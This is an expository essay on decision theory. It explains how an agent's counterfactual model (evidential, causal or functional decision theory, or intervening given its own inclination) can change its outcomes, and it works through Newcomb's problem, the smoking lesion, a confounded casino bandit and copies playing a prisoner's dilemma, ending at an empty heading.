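# Whether the Choice of Counterfactual Model Can Change an Agent's Outcomes

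## How an agent uses counterfactuals to choose

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. A stock example is the claim that a match nobody struck would have lit if someone had struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the example to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to show how much such a claim takes for granted. The match lights only if it is dry, the air holds oxygen, the wind is low, and so on, with no obvious end to the list of conditions. Despite the name, the "if" part can be true. A doctor who says that Jones would look exactly this ill if he had swallowed arsenic may be arguing that he did swallow it.

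Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, relies on counterfactual claims. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. To prefer one action to another, the agent needs to estimate what each would bring about. It will take only one, so its estimates for the others describe events that never occur. The agent's counterfactual model is the rule that turns its beliefs and a supposed action into an expected result. For example, one commuter estimates a drive by averaging her own past trips, while another divides the distance by the speed limit. Their counterfactual models differ, but they may still choose the same road. Theorists have argued for decades about which rule is right. Whether the choice of rule leaves the agent worse off is a separate question, and sometimes it does not.

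### The decision loop

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a seemingly trivial procedure in which the agent calculates the utility to expect if it took each available action, then selects the action with the highest expected utility.

The agent starts with beliefs expressed as probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain. For each action it considers, it supposes that it takes the action and uses its counterfactual model to assign an expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For example, a walker might assign a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk carrying an umbrella, 6 to a rainy walk under the umbrella and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and carrying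 it has 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. The walker therefore takes the umbrella, and gets an actual utility of 6 if it rains or 8 if it doesn't.

In symbols, write M for the counterfactual model and Û_M(a) for the estimate it gives to action a. The agent takes

a* = arg max Û_M(a),

which just means the action with the highest estimate, and then receives U(a*), the actual utility. M appears in the first expression and not in the second, so it can affect the result only by way of a*, unless something in the world responds to M directly.

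An agent often does better by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. For example, a policy could be to take the umbrella if the sky is grey and leave it otherwise. The loop is the same, but with policies instead of single actions.

The contested step is assigning a number to the supposed action. The standard view is that rational agents maximise expected utility, but how to define expected utility is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The umbrella example doesn't show the controversy, because the chance of rain is 30% whichever action the walker supposes.

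### Learning that something is so, and making it so

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, if most people in the street are carrying umbrellas, the chance of rain today is high. An intervention sets something from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, so handing out umbrellas does not make rain more likely. An agent can suppose an action in either way. The conditional expectation E(U | A = a) is the result to expect on learning that the action happens, and the interventional expectation E(U | do(A = a)) is the result to expect if someone set the action from outside.

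Computing an intervention requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. In an example from Anna Salamon's blog post *Decision theory* (2009), the season affects whether the day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. To work out whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, an agent keeps the day at Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny, ignores the season, and recomputes the crowd. Setting the weather gives the agent no evidence about the season, although learning that Wednesday was sunny could.

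Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic where the two expectations rank the options in opposite orders. Patients' ages run evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to the rest. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if younger than 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if younger than 0.4 minus some amount, say 0.1. So treatment 0 is better: give it to everybody and 40% recover, against 30% for the other. In the clinic's records, though, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. An agent that reads its estimates straight off those records picks the worse treatment. (Whether an agent that conditions has to treat its own choice like the physicians' choices is a dispute in itself.)

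### Two routes

A wrong ranking caused the harm in the clinic, and a smaller example isolates that error. A traveller can take route A or route B, which are actually worth 7 and 5 to her.

| Estimate for A (really 7) | Estimate for B (really 5) | Route taken | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | A | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | B | 5 | 2 |

The estimates 3 for A and 1 for B are each off by 4, but the traveller still chooses A, the better route. The estimates 4 and 6 are closer to the truth on both routes, off by only 3 and 1, but they lead the traveller to choose B, which leaves the traveller 2 worse off. An error common to both routes cancels out of the comparison. The order flips only when the estimates overstate B relative to A by more than the true gap of 2. The second pair puts B 1 too high and A 3 too low, a difference of 4.

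*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) makes this point about firms that decide which customers should get an offer. If an offer pays for itself whenever it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1%, then overestimating an effect that is already above 1% doesn't change the decision. The paper evaluates a decision rule by its regret, which is the expected difference between the best result available and the result the rule obtains. The last column of the table shows regret.

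A counterfactual model can change an agent's outcomes in three ways. It can change which action the agent ranks first, how others who predict the agent respond to it, and what the agent gets to observe and learn.

As an example of prediction, suppose a road operator has a copy of the traveller's navigation program and runs it the night before. If the program is going to choose A, the operator puts a toll of 3 on both roads. Route A is better by 2 with or without the toll. Yet a traveller whose program estimates 3 for A and 1 for B takes A, pays the toll and ends up with 4, while a traveller whose program estimates 4 for A and 6 for B takes B free of charge and ends up with 5, despite ranking the roads wrongly. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty depending on what it expects the agent to choose, has the same structure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski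 and Garrabrant, 2019) offers a less contrived case, in which an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is a superb judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even when sure of getting away with it. The applicant's reasoning about theft therefore affects whether she gets the job, before she has any opportunity to steal.

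In the earlier example without tolls, the traveller can learn by revising her estimates after each trip. If she starts with estimates of 4 for A and 6 for B, she takes B, gets 5, and lowers her estimate for B to 5. That estimate is now correct and still above her estimate for A, so she keeps taking B. She earns 2 less each day than she would on A, but never sees anything that contradicts her estimates. A second traveller, who starts with estimates of 5.5 for A and 6 for B, also takes B on the first day and gets 5. Her revised estimate for B is below 5.5, so she tries A the next day, gets 7, and stays with it. The two travellers make the same choice and get the same result on the first day, but they earn different amounts from then on because they started with different estimates for A.

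The choice between two counterfactual models cannot change an agent's results if both models rank the same action first at every decision the agent actually faces, and if nothing else in the world responds to which model the agent uses. The results then depend only on the agent's actions and on chance, and the actions are the same under either model. Agreement about today's decision is not enough, because the models may still favor different actions later.

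*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) formalizes the requirement that nothing but the action responds to how the agent decides. The condition is U(a, d) = U(a) for every act a and every decision theory d, which means that once the act is fixed, the theory behind it has no further effect on utility. A predictor that can detect the agent's decision theory breaks this condition. In Sjölander's example, a theory breaks it by making its followers excessively introspective and therefore less happy, whatever they choose. Some well-known disagreements between decision theories disappear where only the action depends on how the agent decides. Causal decision theory ranks actions by interventional expectation, while functional decision theory selects the output of the agent's decision procedure that would be best if every instance of the procedure gave it. *Functional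 Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the two behave alike when the agent's own action is the only thing that depends on the procedure.

### Only one estimate meets a result

The traveller never corrects her estimate for A because she doesn't take A and so has no result to check it against, not because she is careless. Each pass through the loop ends with one action and one result, which directly tests only the estimate for that action. Even this test is weak when chance is involved: a walker who expected 7.4 and got 6 may still have estimated correctly. Trying B on Monday and A on Tuesday gives a figure for each, but using Tuesday's figure to judge what A would have brought on Monday assumes that the two days were alike, which is another counterfactual.

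The problem is severe in politics because a country cannot rerun a year under the opposition's plan. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government whose decisions have visible results and an opposition whose rejected advice has none. If both sides back the option they think best, an observer cannot tell from the record whether following the opposition would have gone better. If the two sides instead compete to look better informed and commit to their choices at the same moment, there is a scoring rule that identifies the better informed side in the long run. But with two options, no such rule guarantees more welfare than choosing at random, which guarantees half of what the best decisions would bring.

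Demski and Garrabrant describe a general pattern in which an agent's counterfactual model underrates an action, so the agent avoids it and may not get the feedback that would have corrected the rating.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Saying that the routes are "really worth" 7 and 5 assumes that there is a fixed function from the traveller's action to her result. That assumption is harmless for some agents. Demski and Garrabrant introduce one called Alexei, who is playing a video game that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, he isn't in it, and he never has to think about himself. For him, choosing well means finding the input that gives the best output.

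Emmy, their other character, is part of the world she acts on. Her action is a fact about that world, and she will take only one, so it is unclear what would make a claim about the other actions true. She is also smaller than the world and made of the same material, so it can contain copies of her and people who can predict her. Soares and Fallenstein reduce the difficulty to a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will give exactly one output, so evaluating the alternatives means constructing an environment in which the program does something it does not actually do.

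Much of the standard theory is about agents like Alexei, who are not part of their environment. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, considers every computable environment it might face but does not treat itself as part of any of them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist, an agent that assumes nothing in the environment can affect its policy.

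A self-modelling agent includes itself in its model of the world, so it may predict its own choice. Someone who sets her alarm twenty minutes early because she knows she will press snooze is reasoning this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives such an agent a predictive model with two parts. The self-model gives the probability of the agent's next action, given its actions and observations so far. The environment model gives the probability of its next observation, given that history and the next action. The agent updates its beliefs on both what it does and what it then observes, so its own action can count as evidence about the world, for instance about what similar agents will do.

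Unlike Alexei, this agent does not have a function from actions to results. Its model produces actions and observations together, so the agent has to extract that function before it can maximise anything. Meulemans and colleagues see two main ways to do this. The agent can condition on the action, treating it as evidence, or it can intervene on the action and update only on what it observes. They build on conditioning, partly because present-day foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. They also have to assume that the agent gives every action a nonzero probability, since a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. An agent that already knows its own choice does not meet that assumption, because it gives every other action zero probability.

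## Conditioning on an action, intervening on it, and using one's own inclination

In the clinic, age influenced both the treatment a patient got and the chance of recovery, so anyone who judged the treatments by the records ranked them in the wrong order. An agent's own choice can be misleading evidence in the same way, because whatever inclines the agent towards an action may also affect the outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) treat this possibility differently.

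### What each formula holds fixed

Let s stand for a possible state of the world, and U(a, s) for the utility of taking action a in that state. An EDT agent takes the action with the highest conditional expectation,

E(U | A = a) = Σ_s P(s | A = a) · U(a, s),

and a CDT agent takes the action with the highest interventional expectation,

E(U | do(A = a)) = Σ_s P(s | do(A = a)) · U(a, s).

EDT and CDT use the same utilities but weight them by different probabilities. When an EDT agent supposes an action, it keeps its beliefs about which things are correlated and revises its beliefs about anything the action is evidence about, including the past. A CDT agent revises only its beliefs about the action's effects, so if the state was settled before the agent acts, P(s | do(A = a)) equals P(s).

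The two theories often use the same weights. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who thinks she has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. If studying causes the higher chance of passing, the weights of 90% and 20% are right under either theory, and she studies.

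Philosophers developed CDT before the do notation existed, and they formulated it differently. In a 1972 letter described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each state by the probability of the conditional "if I did a, s would obtain". This is awkward for actions with chancy outcomes, because there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. David Lewis avoided the problem in 1981 by averaging over complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The versions make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions.

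The two theories also need different data. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that an EDT agent can estimate its weights by watching similar agents face the same decision. A CDT agent needs, in principle, a trial that randomly assigns actions to similar agents. If the decision involves a predictor, the predictor must not anticipate the assignment.

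### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it, William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this.

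| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, let utility equal dollars. An agent that conditions treats its choice as evidence about the prediction:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent that intervenes on its action assigns the same probability, q, to the opaque box being full whichever action it supposes, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent can choose without estimating q.

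Conditioning favours one box even when the predictor is very poor. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, whichever choice the agent makes. One box is then worth 1,000,000p, and two boxes are worth 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One box is better when

2,000,000p > 1,001,000, that is, when p > 0.5005.

A predictor that is right 51% of the time is accurate enough to favor taking one box, with an expected payoff of $510,000 for one box against $491,000 for two. The threshold is close to 50% because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. With a small prize x and a large prize z, the threshold is 1/2 + x/(2z), so if the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

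The same conflict arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two partners in crime each choose whether to confess. In the textbook's version, a prisoner who confesses serves 5 years if her partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent. If she stays silent, she serves 8 years or 1, respectively. Confessing is better for her whatever the partner does, so intervening favours it. But suppose she is 80% confident that they will choose alike because the partner is so similar to her. Conditioning then gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 expected years for silence and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for confession. With these sentences, conditioning favours silence only if the probability that they choose alike is above two thirds, well above the 50.05% threshold in the problem with boxes.

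The textbook defends two-boxing with the example of a friend who helped to fill the boxes and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance and can follow the advice without hearing it. Defenders of one-boxing answer that people who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000. Whether this small payoff counts against their reasoning is a separate dispute.

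An agent who conditions on her action may also pay to avoid information. Suppose someone offers to open the opaque box before she chooses. Once she can see the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so conditioning also favours taking both boxes, as MacDermott and colleagues note. If the predictor anticipates this with its usual accuracy, an EDT agent who looks can expect only 11,000, so she would pay up to 979,000 to keep the box shut. The textbook sets a version of this as an exercise, in which a demon threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent pays £100,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she has no reason to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

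### The smoking lesion

The standard case against EDT has the same structure, but conditioning does worse in it. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek describes a case in which smoking does not cause cancer. Some people are born with a brain lesion that causes them both to smoke and to get cancer, and smokers are no more likely to get cancer than non-smokers with the same lesion status. Tobacco companies similarly suggested in the 1950s that a genetic disposition explained why smokers got more cancer.

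A made-up population of 800 people shows how the numbers can work.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 350 | 315 | 50 | 45 |
| No lesion | 50 | 5 | 350 | 35 |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Cancer develops in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. But most smokers have the lesion and most non-smokers don't, so cancer is four times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

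The textbook gives utilities for someone who enjoys smoking a little and fears cancer a lot: 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. Conditioning gives 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for smoking and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for abstaining. Intervening leaves the chance of the lesion at one half, so the chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% for either act. Smoking is then worth −4 and abstaining −5.

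Abstaining does not affect the lesion, so the EDT agent gives up a pleasure worth 1 and gets only good news about herself. This is hard to defend. Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem would smoke in this one, so they need a principle that distinguishes the two cases. One proposal, from functional decision theory, is that the agent's decision procedure influences the prediction but not the lesion.

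### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have another answer, which keeps the formula but disputes the numbers. The table describes what an outsider learns on hearing that somebody smokes, but the agent can know more than an outsider. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", she can notice the craving before she decides. She then already has the evidence of the lesion that her choice to smoke would otherwise have given her.

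Suppose that 90% of the people who feel the craving have the lesion. An agent who feels it should put her chance of cancer at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, what she goes on to do tells her nothing more. With T for the craving,

P(cancer | smoke, T) = P(cancer | abstain, T) = 0.82.

Conditioning now gives −7.2 for smoking and −8.2 for abstaining, so smoking is better by 1, as it is for a CDT agent. Someone who feels no craving has a lower chance of cancer, but smoking is still better by 1. The craving "screens off" the act from the lesion: once the agent knows about the craving, the act gives no further evidence about the lesion.

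Similarly, a physician in the clinic who knows a patient's age can condition on it along with the treatment, which removes the false ranking. So an agent that conditions must use everything it knows, including what it knows about its own motives, and need not infer its prospects from other people's records. When this knowledge screens off the act from everything the act doesn't cause, EDT and CDT agents act the same way, so which model they use cannot affect their outcomes.

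It is hard to show that agents always know enough. A comment on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* proposes a lesion that causes a preference for smoking and also weakens resistance to it, for instance by making people good at rationalising. Suppose that 95% of cravers with the lesion smoke, but only 50% of cravers without it do. Among cravers, those who smoke then have about an 86% chance of cancer, and those who abstain about 48%. Conditioning gives expected utilities of roughly −7.6 for smoking and −4.8 for abstaining, so the EDT agent again abstains for no benefit. The commenter accepts this result and thinks abstaining would be right here. Another commenter replies that the agent should still smoke, since choosing to smoke does not cause cancer.

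An EDT agent could try to save the defence by introspecting further, and perhaps she can also feel her resistance failing. But she may be unable to observe some of what produces her choice, and then the act still gives her new evidence. If she instead knows every influence on her choice, she may already know what she will choose, and then she cannot condition on the alternatives.

Arif Ahmed's *Causation and Decision* (2010) objects from an evidentialist position. If motives always screen off acts from whatever those acts don't cause, EDT becomes CDT in practice. Ahmed argues that this brings unacceptable instability in cases where the correct action is obvious. Death in Damascus, which Kocurek uses against CDT, illustrates this kind of instability. Death has announced that he is coming tomorrow, guided by a reliable book written in advance. The agent can spend a peaceful evening in Damascus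 or make an exhausting journey to Aleppo. The more confident she becomes that she will stay, the more likely it is that Death will be in Damascus, and the better fleeing looks. As she leans towards fleeing, staying looks better again. An agent that conditions on its act alone stays and enjoys the evening. Ahmed concludes that an ordinary deliberator should sometimes treat the past as subject to her present choice. This gives up the defence and keeps the verdicts it was supposed to avoid.

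The defence also has a drawback in Newcomb's problem, where it can lead an EDT agent to take both boxes. Suppose the predictor detects last night's inclination, and the agent can feel the same inclination today. If she feels drawn to one box, the opaque box is very probably full whatever she now does. Her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so conditioning favours taking both by 1,000, just as intervening does. An introspective EDT agent will take one box only if the predictor tracks something she cannot observe before she chooses, such as the outcome of her deliberation. A defender who wants EDT agents to smoke and also to take one box therefore has to say that agents can observe their motives well enough in the first case but not in the second. That could be true, but it depends on how the lesion and the predictor work, which the decision formulas do not specify.

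### Intervening given one's own inclination

In the tickle defence, knowing one's inclination makes the act uninformative. The inclination can also be useful in its own right, as a clue to hidden conditions that determine which action is better. A third counterfactual model uses it this way. Let I be what the agent is about to do before reflecting, and let U_a be the utility it would get if someone set its action to a. The agent picks the action with the highest

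E(U_a | I = i).

It takes the inclination as evidence, and then supposes an intervention that may overrule it.

Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions into seeing, doing and imagining, and E(U_a | I = i) belongs to the top layer, imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" as an example of doing and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" as an example of imagining. The second question is about someone who took the aspirin, and its answer depends on what would have happened if she hadn't. Similarly, E(U_a | I = i) combines a fact about what an agent was about to do with the result of its doing something else.

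Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show how much the difference can matter, using an imaginary casino with two slot machines. The casino has discovered that a gambler's choice of machine depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The gamblers don't know this. Each factor is present half the time, independently of the other. The casino programs the machines to detect both factors and sets the chances of winning based on them.

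| Situation (each 25%) | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk, not blinking | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their impulses win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so state inspectors run a randomised trial, paying players to use a randomly chosen machine. The players win 30% of the time on each machine, so the casino passes.

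The conditional expectations for the two machines tie at 0.15 and the interventional expectations tie at 0.30, so neither gives a reason to prefer one machine to the other. But a gambler who notices an impulse towards machine 1 can infer that she is either sober at a quiet machine or drunk at a blinking one. There, machine 1 pays out with probability 0.10 or 0.20, for an average of 0.15, and machine 2 with probability 0.50 or 0.40, for an average of 0.45. If her impulse is towards machine 2, the figures are reversed. She should therefore always play the machine she doesn't feel like playing, and she will win three times as often as the ordinary gambler.

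She can work this out without knowing about the drink or the lights. Half of all gamblers lean towards machine 2 and win 15% of the time on it. If everyone played machine 2, 30% would win. So the gamblers who lean towards machine 1 must win on machine 2 at a rate w that satisfies

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w = 0.30,

which gives w = 0.45. The observational records and the randomised trial are each useless for choosing a machine, but together they give the answer. With more than two options this algebra is not enough in general. Someone then has to stop players just before they act, record the impulse, and only then assign a machine at random.

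An inclination does not always have this value. In the smoking lesion problem, the craving changes the agent's estimate of how ill she will be, but smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the lesion. In the casino, by contrast, the hidden conditions change which action is better.

### Learning from an impulse

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also tested whether a learning algorithm could discover the right policy. Standard algorithms that ignored the impulse did no better on the casino's machines than a coin flip. The researchers then compared three versions of Thompson sampling, which picks each option about as often as the evidence so far makes it likely to be the best. One version ignored the impulse, and another treated it as extra context. The new "causal" version also used the impulse, but took its initial estimate of what following an impulse pays from the records of ordinary gamblers.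 Each version played 1,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

A second set-up used different payouts. Machine 1 paid ordinary gamblers more than machine 2 did (0.40 against 0.15), but under random assignment machine 2 paid more (0.375 against 0.35). The payout table implies that a gambler who always goes against impulse would average 0.45, more than by following it (0.275) or by always playing the same machine.

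| Version of Thompson sampling | Total regret, first casino | Total regret, second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the impulse | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses the impulse as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal version | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The figure of 150 is the expected shortfall for an algorithm that never learns anything useful, since it wins 0.30 per round instead of the available 0.45, a gap of 0.15 in each of 1,000 rounds. Most of the improvement comes from paying attention to the impulse at all. The rest is plausibly because the causal version didn't have to spend rounds learning how much following an impulse wins.

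That makes it doubtful that the casino refutes CDT as philosophers understand it. In MacDermott and colleagues' formula for CDT, the agent intervenes on its action given everything it has observed. Under that formula, an agent that counts its own impulse as an observation gets 0.45. The CDT agent who gets 0.30 has a model that doesn't represent the impulse separately from the action, so setting the action removes the impulse too. An EDT agent who has watched herself act against her impulses often enough could also reach 0.45. The casino does show that an agent relying on a correct estimate of each action's average effect can miss out on a lot of money when it knows something about itself that the average leaves out.

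Intervening on too many variables can waste information in the same way. The 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning by Bareinboim and colleagues includes an example that one can picture as two switches and a hidden coin. If the agent leaves the second switch alone, it copies the first when the coin shows tails and reverses it when the coin shows heads. The agent wins if the second switch is on when the coin shows tails, or off when it shows heads. An agent that turns on the first switch and leaves the second alone therefore wins every time. An agent that sets both wins half the time, however long it practises, because the second switch no longer responds to the coin. The same work extends the use of impulses to decisions made in sequence, and considers machines that take a human's inclination as input. Such a machine may perform worse if it ignores the human, so the planner has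 to trade performance against autonomy.

Consulting a single impulse may not be an agent's best strategy. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a woman who wants to stay within her daily limit on a social media platform that exploits her habits. Each evening she uses the platform on a desktop computer or her phone, and the device affects both her chance of keeping to the limit and the advertisements she sees.

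| How she chooses the device | Evenings within her limit |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
| Chooses at random, or sticks to one device | 70% |
| Takes the best device given her inclination | 75% |
| Also logs in on a random device first, looks at the advertisements, then decides | 80% |

The advertisements from the trial login give further evidence of what the platform has inferred that evening. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no strategy does better in problems with this structure. In their simulations, an ordinary algorithm that treated the inclination and the advertisements only as extra context had much higher regret. This is stronger evidence for modelling the causal relations explicitly than the 2015 experiment, in which the context version performed nearly as well.

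Their proof depends on working out which counterfactuals an experimenter can sample. They assume that a person or object can go through a given causal process only once, so a patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it. An experimenter can still sometimes feed different values of one variable to different processes. For instance, auditors who suspect an automated speeding-ticket system of penalising red cars can recolour a blue car in the video. The software then receives footage of a red car, although other drivers reacted to a blue one. Park and Lee build this kind of action into learning problems and give rules, based on a causal diagram, for discarding actions that cannot beat the remaining ones. They also insist on stating which experiments are available, because a counterfactual can be mathematically precise but impossible to test.

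### Models that agree on every intervention

No experiment can sample the counterfactual pair of results that the same individual would get from two different actions. Two causal models can therefore make the same predictions about every intervention but different ones about individuals. Sjölander gives an example in which smoking leaves some people well off and others badly off, and a variation on it shows how much such predictions can differ.

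| Share of people who are | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well off only if they smoke | 60% | 20% |
| Well off only if they abstain | 40% | 0% |
| Well off either way | 0% | 40% |
| Badly off either way | 0% | 40% |

In both populations, 60% are well off if everyone smokes and 40% are if everyone abstains. In population 1, every well-off smoker would have been badly off without smoking, but in population 2 this is true of only one in three.

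An agent that chooses by interventional expectation compares 0.6 with 0.4 and smokes, whichever population it believes it belongs to, so being wrong about the population does not worsen its outcome. Similarly, choosing between two models makes no difference to the agent's outcome if both give the same E(U | do(A = a)) for every available action, as long as the agent uses nothing else from them, breaks ties in the same way, and faces no predictor that responds to the model itself.

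The disagreement matters once the agent can learn something about its own case before acting. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory" in which each agent maximises its own counterfactual utility instead of the population's average. If everyone in population 1 knew their own type, all of them could be well off, compared with 60% when everyone does what is best on average. The same knowledge would not help anyone in population 2, because nobody there does better by abstaining.

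Randomly assigning people to smoke or abstain would never reveal which population they came from, but recording their inclinations first might. If the people inclined to smoke did better when assigned to abstain, that would rule out population 2.

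## Supposing that the decision procedure, or what it observed, had been different

The interventions described so far set an action without changing what produced it. An agent can also ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output, or what it would be doing now if it had observed something else. Either question can change which option looks best, even if the agent's beliefs about the actual facts stay the same.

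### Two copies of one program

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
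| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the copy cooperates. If the agent varies only its own act, p stays the same, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. If the agent instead varies the output of the program that it and the copy both run, the copy's act changes too.

| What the agent varies | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice | Result |
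|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own act | 2p | 2p + 1 | Defect | 1 |
| The output of the shared program | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 2 |

The case for defecting relies on payoffs of 3 and 0, which never occur between exact copies. The defecting agent can still predict its own result correctly. Once it works out that it will defect, it should set p to 0, which makes defecting worth 1 and cooperating worth 0. It does get 1, and because it never cooperates, it never finds out that cooperating would have given it 2.

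Many decision theorists think defecting is rational anyway, because the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein object that one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects, so the agent should not treat the copy's act as fixed.

As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the copies do not have to be exact. With these payoffs, the chance of a match only has to be above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent could be in this position with its own programmers, who might predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

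### Functional decision theory

An EDT agent also cooperates with its copy, since its own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the same act for a different reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and tells the agent to choose the output that would have the best results wherever something computes that function.

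Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other to show it. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and count causal dependence as a special case of it. Mere correlation does not qualify, because if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green.

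FDT treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently. The predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning, so the prediction depends on what that reasoning concludes, but whether the agent has the lesion does not depend on that reasoning. An FDT agent therefore takes one box, as an EDT agent does, and smokes, as a CDT agent does.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the distinction by imagining two offers to a CDT agent. The first, made before the predictor acts, would bind her to take one box. The second, made before any cancer spreads, would bind her not to smoke. She would gladly accept the first but decline the second, because refusing to smoke would not improve her chance of survival. So the two problems differ in a way that matters even by CDT's standards.

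In symbols, let x be what the agent has observed, and let F(x) be a variable in its model that stands for the output of its decision procedure on that input. An FDT agent takes the action a with the highest

E(U | do(F(x) = a)),

while a CDT agent takes the one with the highest

E(U | do(A = a), X = x).

A CDT agent intervenes on a physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on a fact about what a procedure outputs. A CDT agent also updates its beliefs on the observation x, but an FDT agent uses x only to pick out which output to vary. In the full formula, the procedure's inputs also include the agent's probabilities and a graph of what depends on what, so the model must contain a variable for the output of the calculation that uses the model. This is harmless because the agent can have a variable for that output without knowing its value.

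### Where each theory intervenes

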